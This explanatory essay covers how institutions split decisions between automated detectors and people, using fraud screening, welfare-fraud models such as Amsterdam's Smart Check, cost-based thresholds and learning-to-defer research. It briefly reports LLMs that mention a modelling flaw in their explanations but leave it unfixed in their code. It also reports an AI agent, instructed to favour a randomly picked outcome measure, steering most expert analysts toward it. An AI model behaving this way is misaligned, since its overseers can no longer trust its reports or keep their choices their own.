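# Dividing authority between automated detection and human decision-making

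## The chain from detection to decision

Many institutions now use software to find cases that need attention and take a first step on them, while people set the aims and decide the outcome. Welfare agencies do this with benefit claims, hospitals with scans, and banks with payments. This divides each decision among several people and at least one machine, each acting at a different time and on different information. The results depend on the software's accuracy and on who has which powers at each stage.

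Take a bank that screens transfers for fraud. Its software scores every payment, freezes a few and passes those to staff. On a Tuesday evening a customer tries to send £4,000 to an account she has never paid before. (The bank, the customer and the figures are invented.)

### From policy to appeal

Work on her case began months earlier, when the bank's board and its risk committee decided what the software should look for. They could have limited it to payments that thieves make from stolen accounts, or included payments that customers make themselves after a con artist deceives them. They also chose which customers may face delays and how to weigh a false positive (a harmless payment that the software flags) against a false negative (a fraud that it misses). Making these choices is called *value-setting*, and lawmakers and regulators do part of it from outside, for instance when they determine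 who bears the loss from a fraud. The committee hands its policy to data scientists, who turn it into a model and a threshold, the score above which the bank flags a payment or acts on it.

*Detection* takes a fraction of a second. The software, or detector, compares the transfer with the customer's past payments, the phone she is using and whatever the bank knows about the receiving account. It returns a score of 91 out of 100. The threshold is 80, so the detector flags the payment, but the score does not determine what should happen next.

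*Routing* is the rule that sends each case either to automatic handling or to a person. At this bank, cases scoring under 80 go straight through, those scoring from 80 to 90 trigger a text message asking the customer to confirm, and those scoring higher join a queue for staff. Operations managers usually write such rules, based partly on how many staff they have.

An instant transfer completes in seconds, but an analyst will not reach the case for forty minutes, so the software freezes the payment first. This is a *provisional response*, a step the system takes before anyone has looked at the case, which the bank intends to be temporary and reversible. The analyst must then decide quickly whether to release the payment, because the customer may be paying the deposit on a flat.

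*Escalation* passes a case to someone with more authority or different powers. The software first refers her transfer to a fraud analyst, along with the score, the main reasons for the score and the payment history. If the receiving account has collected money from a dozen strangers that week, the analyst can then alert a senior investigator, the police or the bank that holds the account. Only that bank can block the money in the account.

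In the *review*, the analyst reads the file, phones the customer and either confirms the freeze or overrides it, departing from the system's output. The *final decision* settles the case unless someone appeals. The reviewer does not always make it. At this bank, an analyst can release or refuse a single payment, but only a manager can close an account, acting on the analyst's recommendation.

The last stage is the *appeal*. The customer can complain to a separate team in the bank, then to an ombudsman or a court. If she wins, the bank should tell the risk committee and the data scientists, since otherwise the detector will keep flagging people like her. Most payments score below 80 and go through without review or appeal.

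### Why institutions split the work

The most obvious reason is volume. If the bank handles two million transfers a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all would take about 44,000 analysts working seven and a half hours each. If the software sends one payment in a thousand to a person, 45 analysts are enough. Speed matters too, since a check that comes after the money has left is of little use to the customer.

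People remain involved because they can find context that the detector lacks and because they give decisions legitimacy. An analyst on the phone can learn that the customer is buying a car from her cousin, which the detector has no way to record. Van Rooy (2024) points out in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* that prediction is only one part of making a decision. Government decisions especially also involve ethical and other considerations that a forecast leaves out. Someone must also answer for the result. *Team-in-the-loop* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), a study of oversight in the British health service, traces hierarchies of delegation partly to the need to hold staff accountable for what they decide. A customer who cannot get at her own money can reasonably ask for an explanation from someone with the power to change the decision.

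These two sets of reasons are in tension, because the bank employs its 45 analysts to find context but allows them only ten minutes per case.

### From Fitts's list to the stages of automation

The idea of dividing work between people and machines according to what each does best is older than the computers that now do most of that work. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report he edited for a group of ten psychologists, asked which jobs in air-traffic control should go to people and which to machines. The group's answer included a two-column list of what people and machines each do better, which engineers have cited ever since.

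| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, with smooth and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
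| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

The Fitts list assigns detection and pattern perception to people, whereas the bank assigns them to machines. Fitts and his colleagues allowed for such changes by comparing people with "present-day machines" and warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, count machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning and note that statistical prediction already competes with human judgement. They still defend the list because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people tend to hand a job over to a machine that does it better. That principle has lasted well, but the list's division of tasks is out of date, and at the bank perhaps only improvisation and judgement still belong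 clearly to the analyst.

Two other recommendations in the 1951 report are more relevant to the bank. The psychologists thought people were poor monitors because they get bored and inattentive during long quiet stretches, and doubted that a person watching an automatic system could take over competently when it failed. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, much as railways had relied mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. The bank's software monitors the payments people make, as the psychologists proposed, but its analysts then monitor the software, an arrangement the psychologists distrusted.

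They also held that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. A pilot knows about the ice on the wings and the fuel in the tanks, while a ground controller knows about traffic across a wide area. In a fraud case, similarly, the customer knows whom she meant to pay, while the bank knows what other payments the recipient's account has received. Each needs the other's information to decide well, which is a good reason for the phone call between them.

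Half a century later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, moved the question from who is better to which part of the task a designer should automate, and how far. They distinguished four classes of function:

- acquiring information, as when the bank gathers the details of the payment and the device;
- analysing it, which yields the score;
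- selecting a decision, here whether to hold the payment or let it go;
- implementing the action, the freeze itself.

A designer can automate each class to a different degree. The bank fully automates the first two. It also automates the decision to freeze a payment, but staff decide whether to refuse it permanently. The model starts after someone has decided what to look for and ends with the action, so it excludes value-setting and appeals.

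Van Rooy describes the degrees with a five-step scale from Simmler and Frischknecht. At the first step, the machine offers options and a person picks one. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless someone vetoes the action. At the fourth, it acts and informs people afterwards, and at the fifth, it acts without telling anyone. On a scale like this, a person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person does, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and the person can stop or undo what it does. The bank's analyst is on the loop for the freeze and in the loop for the refusal, so whether the bank "has a human in the loop" can only be usefully answered for a specific action.

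### Whether the two kinds of work come apart

Critics object that all such schemes treat a task as a set of separable pieces, as if moving one piece to a machine left the rest unchanged. They call this assumption the substitution myth. According to de Winter and Dodou, Dekker and Woods argued that using a computer's strength does not simply make up for a human weakness; it creates new strengths and weaknesses in people, often unexpected ones. They wanted designers to stop asking who does what and ask how to make machines into good team players. Jordan had argued in 1963 that once people become comparable to machines, machines can replace them, and that designers should treat the two as complements. Fitts himself came to have doubts, writing in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" and calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

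This could happen at the bank. Before the software was introduced, an analyst reviewed ordinary payments all day and knew what they looked like. Now the analyst sees only flagged payments, each with a high score at the top of the file. The bank has kept human judgement in the chain, but that judgement may be less sound or less independent than it was before.

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", but their kind of model may not be able to predict those changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the predictions can fail to match what observers see in real settings.

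The defenders give a practical reply. De Winter and Dodou argue that theories of complementarity offer broad insight into what a designer should consider but no explicit answer as to whether to automate a given function. The bank needs an answer, because somebody has to write down whether the software may freeze a payment at nine in the evening. This argument seems right, and it suggests that the stages are a good way to specify who holds which power, though a poor guide to how well a person will use that power after the machine has done its part.

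### The rules behind the chain

Naming the stages does not settle who may fill each role, what they see, or what happens to them when they are wrong. Institutional design here means writing the rules that do. The political economist Elinor Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework sorts the rules of any organised activity into seven kinds. She was interested in rules in use, including the unwritten ones that people learn on the job. Morgan and colleagues apply the seven kinds to AI in public services. For the bank, they might look like this.

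| Kind of rule | What it settles | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Which roles exist | Analyst, senior investigator, manager responsible for the detector, complaints handler |
| Boundary | Who enters and leaves a role | Analysts pass a test before they take cases, and go back to training after repeated errors |
| Choice | What each may do in a given situation | The software may freeze a payment but never refuse one; an analyst may do either |
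| Aggregation | How many people decide, and how their views combine | One analyst settles a payment; closing an account takes an analyst and a manager |
| Information | Who knows what | The analyst sees the score and the reasons; the customer learns of the freeze and how to object |
| Payoff | What rewards and penalties follow | The bank rates analysts on missed frauds and on wrongly held payments |
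| Scope | Which outcomes are possible | A freeze covers one payment and lapses after 24 hours unless a person renews it |

A small change to one part of this arrangement can undo the rest. If the bank penalised analysts only for missed frauds, no sensible analyst would release a doubtful payment, and the power to override would go unused. Leaving out a scope rule is just as serious. Morgan and colleagues note that without one, people can bring about any outcome that is physically possible. A freeze on one transfer could then spread to the whole account, and the customer's rent payment would bounce.

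Their own worked case is the oversight of clinical decisions in England and Wales. It is a conceptual exercise, drawn mostly from published literature and without measurements, but it includes problems that a diagram of the stages would miss. One is a boundary problem. Doctors learn to supervise partly by having done the junior work themselves, so automating that work may leave later doctors less able to oversee the system that does it. Another concerns information, because senior doctors check a recommendation by questioning the junior who made it, and that questioning is harder to reproduce with a software output. The payoffs also differ, since a consultant has professional reasons to train a junior colleague and fewer to correct a model. Health-service employers also had trouble keeping digital specialists, in part because they paid them on an administrative and clerical scale, and few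 such specialists held senior posts.

Morgan and colleagues conclude from this that "team in the loop" describes high-stakes oversight better than "human in the loop". A patient has one named responsible consultant, but the decision draws on juniors, other specialists and the patient, under the more distant oversight of professional regulators. The bank's analyst is in much the same position. Whether the phone call helps depends on the person who wrote the reasons shown on the screen, the manager who set the ten minutes, and whether a colleague is free to give a second opinion.

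Someone also needs the authority to write the rules. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025), which compares Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, applies Ostrom's three tiers of rules to government AI. Constitutional rules allocate the authority to make policy, collective-choice rules specify how those with that authority make it, and operational rules govern daily work. In Kuwait the problems arose above the operational tier. The cabinet, parliament and several regulators shared authority over policy, so each had a chance to block adoption. Confusion over the overlapping mandates of two agencies, one for government information technology and one for communications, delayed data exchange between departments and stalled several AI proposals. A bank can have the same problem on a smaller scale if its risk committee and its data scientists each believe the other chose the threshold.

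## How values enter the detector, and who should set them

A bank's detector must have a threshold, though the bank can end up with one that nobody deliberately chose. Someone also has to decide what the detector should predict, which past cases count as examples of it, and which customers will bear most of the mistakes. Data scientists often make these choices during routine technical work, and each choice affects who gets a frozen payment or a visit from an investigator.

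### Targets and labels

A detector learns from past cases labeled, for example, "fraud" or "not fraud". Institutions often have no record of the thing they care about, so developers use something close to it. One widely used health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Its cost predictions seemed accurate for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score (Zhang and Coston, 2026, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that barriers to care had kept Black patients' spending down.

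*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) considers an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people are late more often because of traffic jams and problems with public transport. If applicants with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further from work, the detector will score them lower even when they do the job better than others. Testing the detector for accuracy will not reveal the problem, because the test uses the same labels. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model may pass an evaluation against one convenient proxy when it is actually predicting something off limits, such as race or gender.

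Past decisions can also distort the labels. A child-welfare office wants to predict how likely a child is to come to harm if the office does not investigate. Its records include both children it did not investigate and children whose families received an investigation and services, which sometimes prevented harm. A model trained on all these records rates families like those the services helped as low-risk, so the office may turn away the cases that respond best to help. One fix is to train only on the cases the office did not investigate. This works if the records contain everything relevant that the screeners knew, and if the office left some cases of every kind uninvestigated.

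Zhang and Coston asked 11 large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write predictive models for situations like this one. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the six older LLMs never dealt with it in child welfare or health care, while the five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In child welfare, 57% of the newer LLMs' responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but didn't adequately fix it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, the success rate rose to 99–100%.

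So LLMs can do this work once somebody has decided what to predict, but people may not be making that decision. Zhang and Coston cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had picked at random and told the analysts' AI agent to favour.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the detector produces a calibrated score, meaning that of the cases it scores at 70%, 70% turn out positive. The right threshold then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP, the cost of a false negative C_FN, and the probability of fraud p. Flagging a payment is a mistake only if the payment is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is fraudulent, so the expected cost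 is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

| A missed fraud, compared with a false alarm | Flag when the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Half as bad | 66.7% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 5 times as bad | 16.7% |
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% |

A bank that takes the last view will freeze many payments that are very probably honest. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment even if it is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a committee can judge how bad freezing an honest payment is relative to missing a fraud without pricing either in pounds.

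The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold t on a calibrated score implies that a missed fraud is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The bank described earlier flags payments at 80 out of 100. If that score were a probability, the bank would be treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed fraud, which would be a strange judgment for a fraud department. More likely, the score is not a probability, or someone chose 80 because it seemed high. Even the common default of 50% is only a convention, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025). It makes good sense when the two errors are equally bad and the model is correctly specified.

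A single threshold may also be too crude, because the consequences of an error vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses it the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $4,000 payment when it exceeds about 2.4%.

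Specialists get such costs wrong too. A published set of German loan data came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. Elkan objects that a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two refusals must cost the same.

Deciding whose costs to count is harder. One of the two cost schemes in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) assigns no cost to rejected people. It suits lending and hiring, where the institution never sees how the people it rejected would have done. An applicant who would have repaid a loan still suffers a loss when rejected, but that loss does not affect the threshold.

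Staffing, rather than values, can also determine the threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) compares thresholds based on predictive performance, including the relative seriousness of different errors, with thresholds that match the number of flags to the available capacity. If the bank raises its threshold because it has only 45 analysts, it is acting as if missed frauds matter less, though nobody decided that they do. The bank could instead hire more analysts, and *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) found that a better model is not always the most valuable improvement an agency can make.

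### When the thing looked for is rare

When the base rate is low, most of a good detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose the bank screens 1,000,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The detector catches 95% of the frauds and flags 1% of the honest transfers.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
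| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (8.7%) are right. For half of the flags to be right, the bank would have to flag fewer than one honest transfer in a thousand without missing any more frauds.

Whether 8.7% is good enough depends on the cost ratio. If a missed fraud is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, catching 950 frauds is worth 19,000 false alarms, and the bank pays only 9,990. If it is 5 times as bad, the catches are worth 4,750 false alarms, and the bank would do better to switch the detector off than to run it at this threshold. (This counts only the harm of the errors, not the staff time spent checking flags.)

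Air travel has the same problem on a larger scale. EU law requires governments to screen passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) reports that even at 99.9% accuracy, this screening would be expected to produce 500,000 false positives a year. Removing bias from the system would not remove these errors. The EU's Court of Justice relies on officials to check each match, and Wernick and colleagues criticise the Court for not accounting for the base rate.

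### How errors fall across groups

An institution can apply one threshold to everyone and still burden some groups more than others. The size of the difference depends on how it is measured, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a detector it built to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and designed tests that the city ran on its own data. The first version of the model produced these results.

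| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

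The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate. The city could not have equalised all four unless the model never flagged anyone wrongly, because the base rates differed. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation worthy", against 47% of the Dutch. Those rates are doubtful because the labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

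Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Officials thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. Someone who believes that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone would choose the false discovery rate, and no statistical test can settle that disagreement.

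### Green's case for institutional oversight

Many governments have approached these problems by requiring a person to check the detector's output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and found two faults. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do the required checks. The requirement also makes a poor algorithm look safe, which lets agencies and vendors adopt it and blame the staff when it fails.

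Green's example is Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes US states that are still writing human review into their rules for public-sector AI, and fears that they will "confuse human presence with human judgment".

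Green proposes a two-stage process that would move the main safeguard to the decision whether to adopt the algorithm. In the first stage, the agency must justify its plan in writing. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open and rigorous testing. Software can do most of the deciding when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps.

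The agency must also prove that its human oversight works. Green suggests experiments with laypeople first, then with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring after launch.

In the second stage, the agency must publish its justification and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved the justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. City departments must report on a proposed system and discuss it at an open meeting before the council votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

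The proposal would make leaders defend the target and the labels before the system harms anyone, which a reviewer looking at one case cannot do. But it requires evidence that is still scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems governments use. Green was also writing about governments. A bank's customers have no equivalent of a council meeting, so a regulator would have to do the reviewing for them.

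### The Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam did much of what Green recommends, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had given the country reason to be careful. Officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, aiming to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those they did investigate. The model used 15 facts about each application, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender and nationality. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

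Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. In response, officials removed age and some other variables, but they continued the project. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

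Before the pilot, the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Officials then ran the same test on their own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

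The data scientists tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and they did the reverse among those who had not merited it. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the measure the city had chosen. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew when measured by the false discovery rate. The gap in false positive rates between parents and everyone else also grew, and the city had not checked whether applicants had children.

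In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had flagged.

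On its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the city instead reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts are open to doubt, because Lighthouse Reports depended on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. With so few applications, some of the swing between groups may also have been chance.

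The threshold was probably part of the trouble. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. If the base rate fell from 50% to 7% and nothing else changed, Elkan's correction for a change in base rate turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of roughly 9%. A threshold of 56% would make sense if a needless investigation were slightly worse than a missed error, whereas a threshold of 9% would make sense if a missed error were about ten times worse. The city had set out to spare people needless investigations, but it may have set its threshold as if it cared far more about missed errors. Lighthouse Reports also judged the threshold too low, but noted that raising it would not obviously have cured the reversed bias.

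Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted perhaps another year of testing. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had just measured bias in their decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because returning to a biased process was also a decision.

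Amsterdam chose its values deliberately and stopped the pilot when the results did not match them, which is more than most of the agencies in Lighthouse Reports' earlier investigations did. But officials set the target, the fairness measure and the threshold before any elected body had debated them, so the pilot tested only the first half of Green's proposal. The pilot also suggests that evidence gathered beforehand will not be enough. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred. Approval would therefore need to cover a limited trial, with agreed grounds for ending it.

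### Expertise and candour

One objection to Green is that elected bodies lack the expertise. Few councillors could explain the difference between a false positive rate and a false discovery rate, and Amsterdam's needed a special technical session on Smart Check after the pilot was over. Still, the professional reviewers approved the project, while the body of benefit recipients and advocates objected, citing the base rate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. People can debate that question about the target without knowing statistics.

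The survey evidence is less encouraging. Wernick and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,550 Finnish adults about false positives in travel screening, and estimated that the public would accept a rate of 14.7% for flights and 9.7% for sea travel, although the consequences for passengers were the same. At the rate for flights, 147,000 of every million innocent passengers would be flagged. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, which may explain the result, but Wernick and colleagues also wonder how well people can take account of harm to others. These problems don't justify leaving the choice to data scientists, but a review body should probably see numbers of people instead of percentages, and hear from those likely to be flagged. It may also need its own technical advisers.

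The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that officials will not state their cost ratios openly. No minister wants to announce that missing one fraud is as bad as investigating 20 innocent families. Secrecy is also sometimes lawful. Finland, for example, keeps the detailed workings of its passenger-screening software secret. Even Amsterdam, which was unusually open, listed its variables in the public register but gave no cost ratio.

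Officials who set a threshold imply a cost ratio even if they never name one, and an auditor with calibrated scores can work it out. They could also present a range of ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), a study of whether to offer donated kidneys in the usual sequence or outside it, uses seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. A fraud department could show its board or council a similar table, with the frauds caught and the honest people delayed at each threshold. The table would tell fraudsters little about how to escape detection, and officials who would never state a ratio such as "twenty to one" in public might still be willing to choose a row.

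## Deciding which cases a person sees

Once staff are involved, a single threshold is not enough, because the bank needs a rule that can approve a payment, block it, or send it to an analyst. It is better to send analysts the cases where they are more likely than the detector to be right than the cases the detector is least sure about. The two sets can differ a good deal.

### Chow's rule

The obvious rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). The paper deals with pattern-recognition machines that can reject a case, that is, decline to classify it. Rejecting more cases leaves fewer errors among the rest, and Chow derived the best available trade-off between errors and rejections.

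Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and passing a case to a person costs c. If the calibrated probability of fraud is p, the software's best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The bank should refer the payment when that number is larger than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this out for two classes:

- if p is above 1 − c, treat the payment as fraud;
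- if p is below c, treat it as honest;
- otherwise, refer it.

Let c be the penalty for sending a case to a person, where a wrong decision has a penalty of 1. If c = 0.2, the software decides cases with an estimated probability above 80% or below 20%, and people review the rest. If c is more than 0.5, people should review no cases, because even deciding by coin toss has an average penalty of only 0.5.

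The rule combines easily with Elkan's unequal costs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed fraud 20 and a review 0.2. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, letting it through has an expected cost of 20p, and refusing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Review costs less than either when p is between 1% and 80%.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, as if the person who receives it were equally accurate on all cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result *learning to defer*. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on a rare, unpigmented form. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form. *Predict Responsibly* also proves that the older approach is the special case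 of learning to defer in which the person's expected error is the same on every case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states the rule precisely. The system defers a case with features x if the probability that the expert gets such a case right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. An institution can also account for the cost of the expert's time.

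Here is how the two rules might treat three kinds of payment at the bank. The accuracies are invented, c is 0.2 in Chow's rule, and the other rule includes no penalty for time.

| Payment | Detector right | Analyst right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large sum to a new payee | 70% | 90% | Analyst | Analyst |
| Customer whom a con artist has coached to lie to the bank | 65% | 55% | Analyst | Detector |
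| Regular support for a relative abroad | 85% | 97% | Detector | Analyst |

The rule also affects fairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if a reviewer is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to the reviewer less often on that group's cases. They tested this with simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get. This is a practical obstacle for any institution, because it needs records of what its own staff decided on cases where it later learned the truth.

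Building the detector first and the routing rule afterwards may also be a mistake. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, with an expert who is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained to fit both groups may fit neither. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger to the expert, but it can learn this only if developers train it and the routing rule together. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces later extensions to several experts, which would suit a bank that has both fraud analysts and money-laundering investigators.

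Most of this work treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but people may try less hard, or trust themselves too much, depending on the machine's output.

### A fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky account for those reactions without modeling them. They define V(x) as the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated assessment x, which in their experiment is the AI's probability that a statement is true. The AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). For example, when it gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and labels it true, it is right 80% of the time. The designer should automate the cases where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x) and give people the rest.

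Someone who weighed the automated assessment sensibly would never be less accurate than the assessment alone, because they could always copy it. Automating some cases raises accuracy only because people don't weigh the assessment sensibly.

The method assumes that V depends only on the probability people see. Someone who sees 70% must do equally well whether 70% is the exact estimate for the statement or the average of a batch of 50% and 90% estimates. If this holds, researchers can measure V once and then predict the accuracy of untried policies.

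In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. They saw an assessment from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, which had no internet access. Participants could use the internet, were given a link to a Google search, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20.

People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but their relative accuracy varied widely with the AI's assessment. When the assessment was 0.5, the AI could do no better than guess, while people got 62% right. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following it. The best policy therefore sends people the statements the AI rates between 0.33 and 0.69 and automates the rest.

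The second stage, in September 2024, used new participants, who judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI settles the clear cases; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI settles the clear cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
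| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(The 73.5% in the fourth row is the first-stage result itself.)

Selective routing beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and beat people with full AI help by 2.6. Once the AI had handled the clear cases, showing people its assessment of the others made no detectable difference. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal statistical rule using both the AI's assessment and each person's own estimate would reach 75.3%. So in this task, deciding who handles which case achieved almost all of the possible gain from combining people and AI.

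The assumption was fairly accurate. It was most clearly wrong in the last row, where people without help did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this did only modest damage and that participants' overconfidence was a larger problem. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their distrust of the AI by only 0.1. An earlier study found that professional radiologists trusted AI too little and showed no sign of overconfidence. A hospital therefore can't use the later study's 0.33 and 0.69 and would have to measure V with its own staff.

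### Routing with a stronger model

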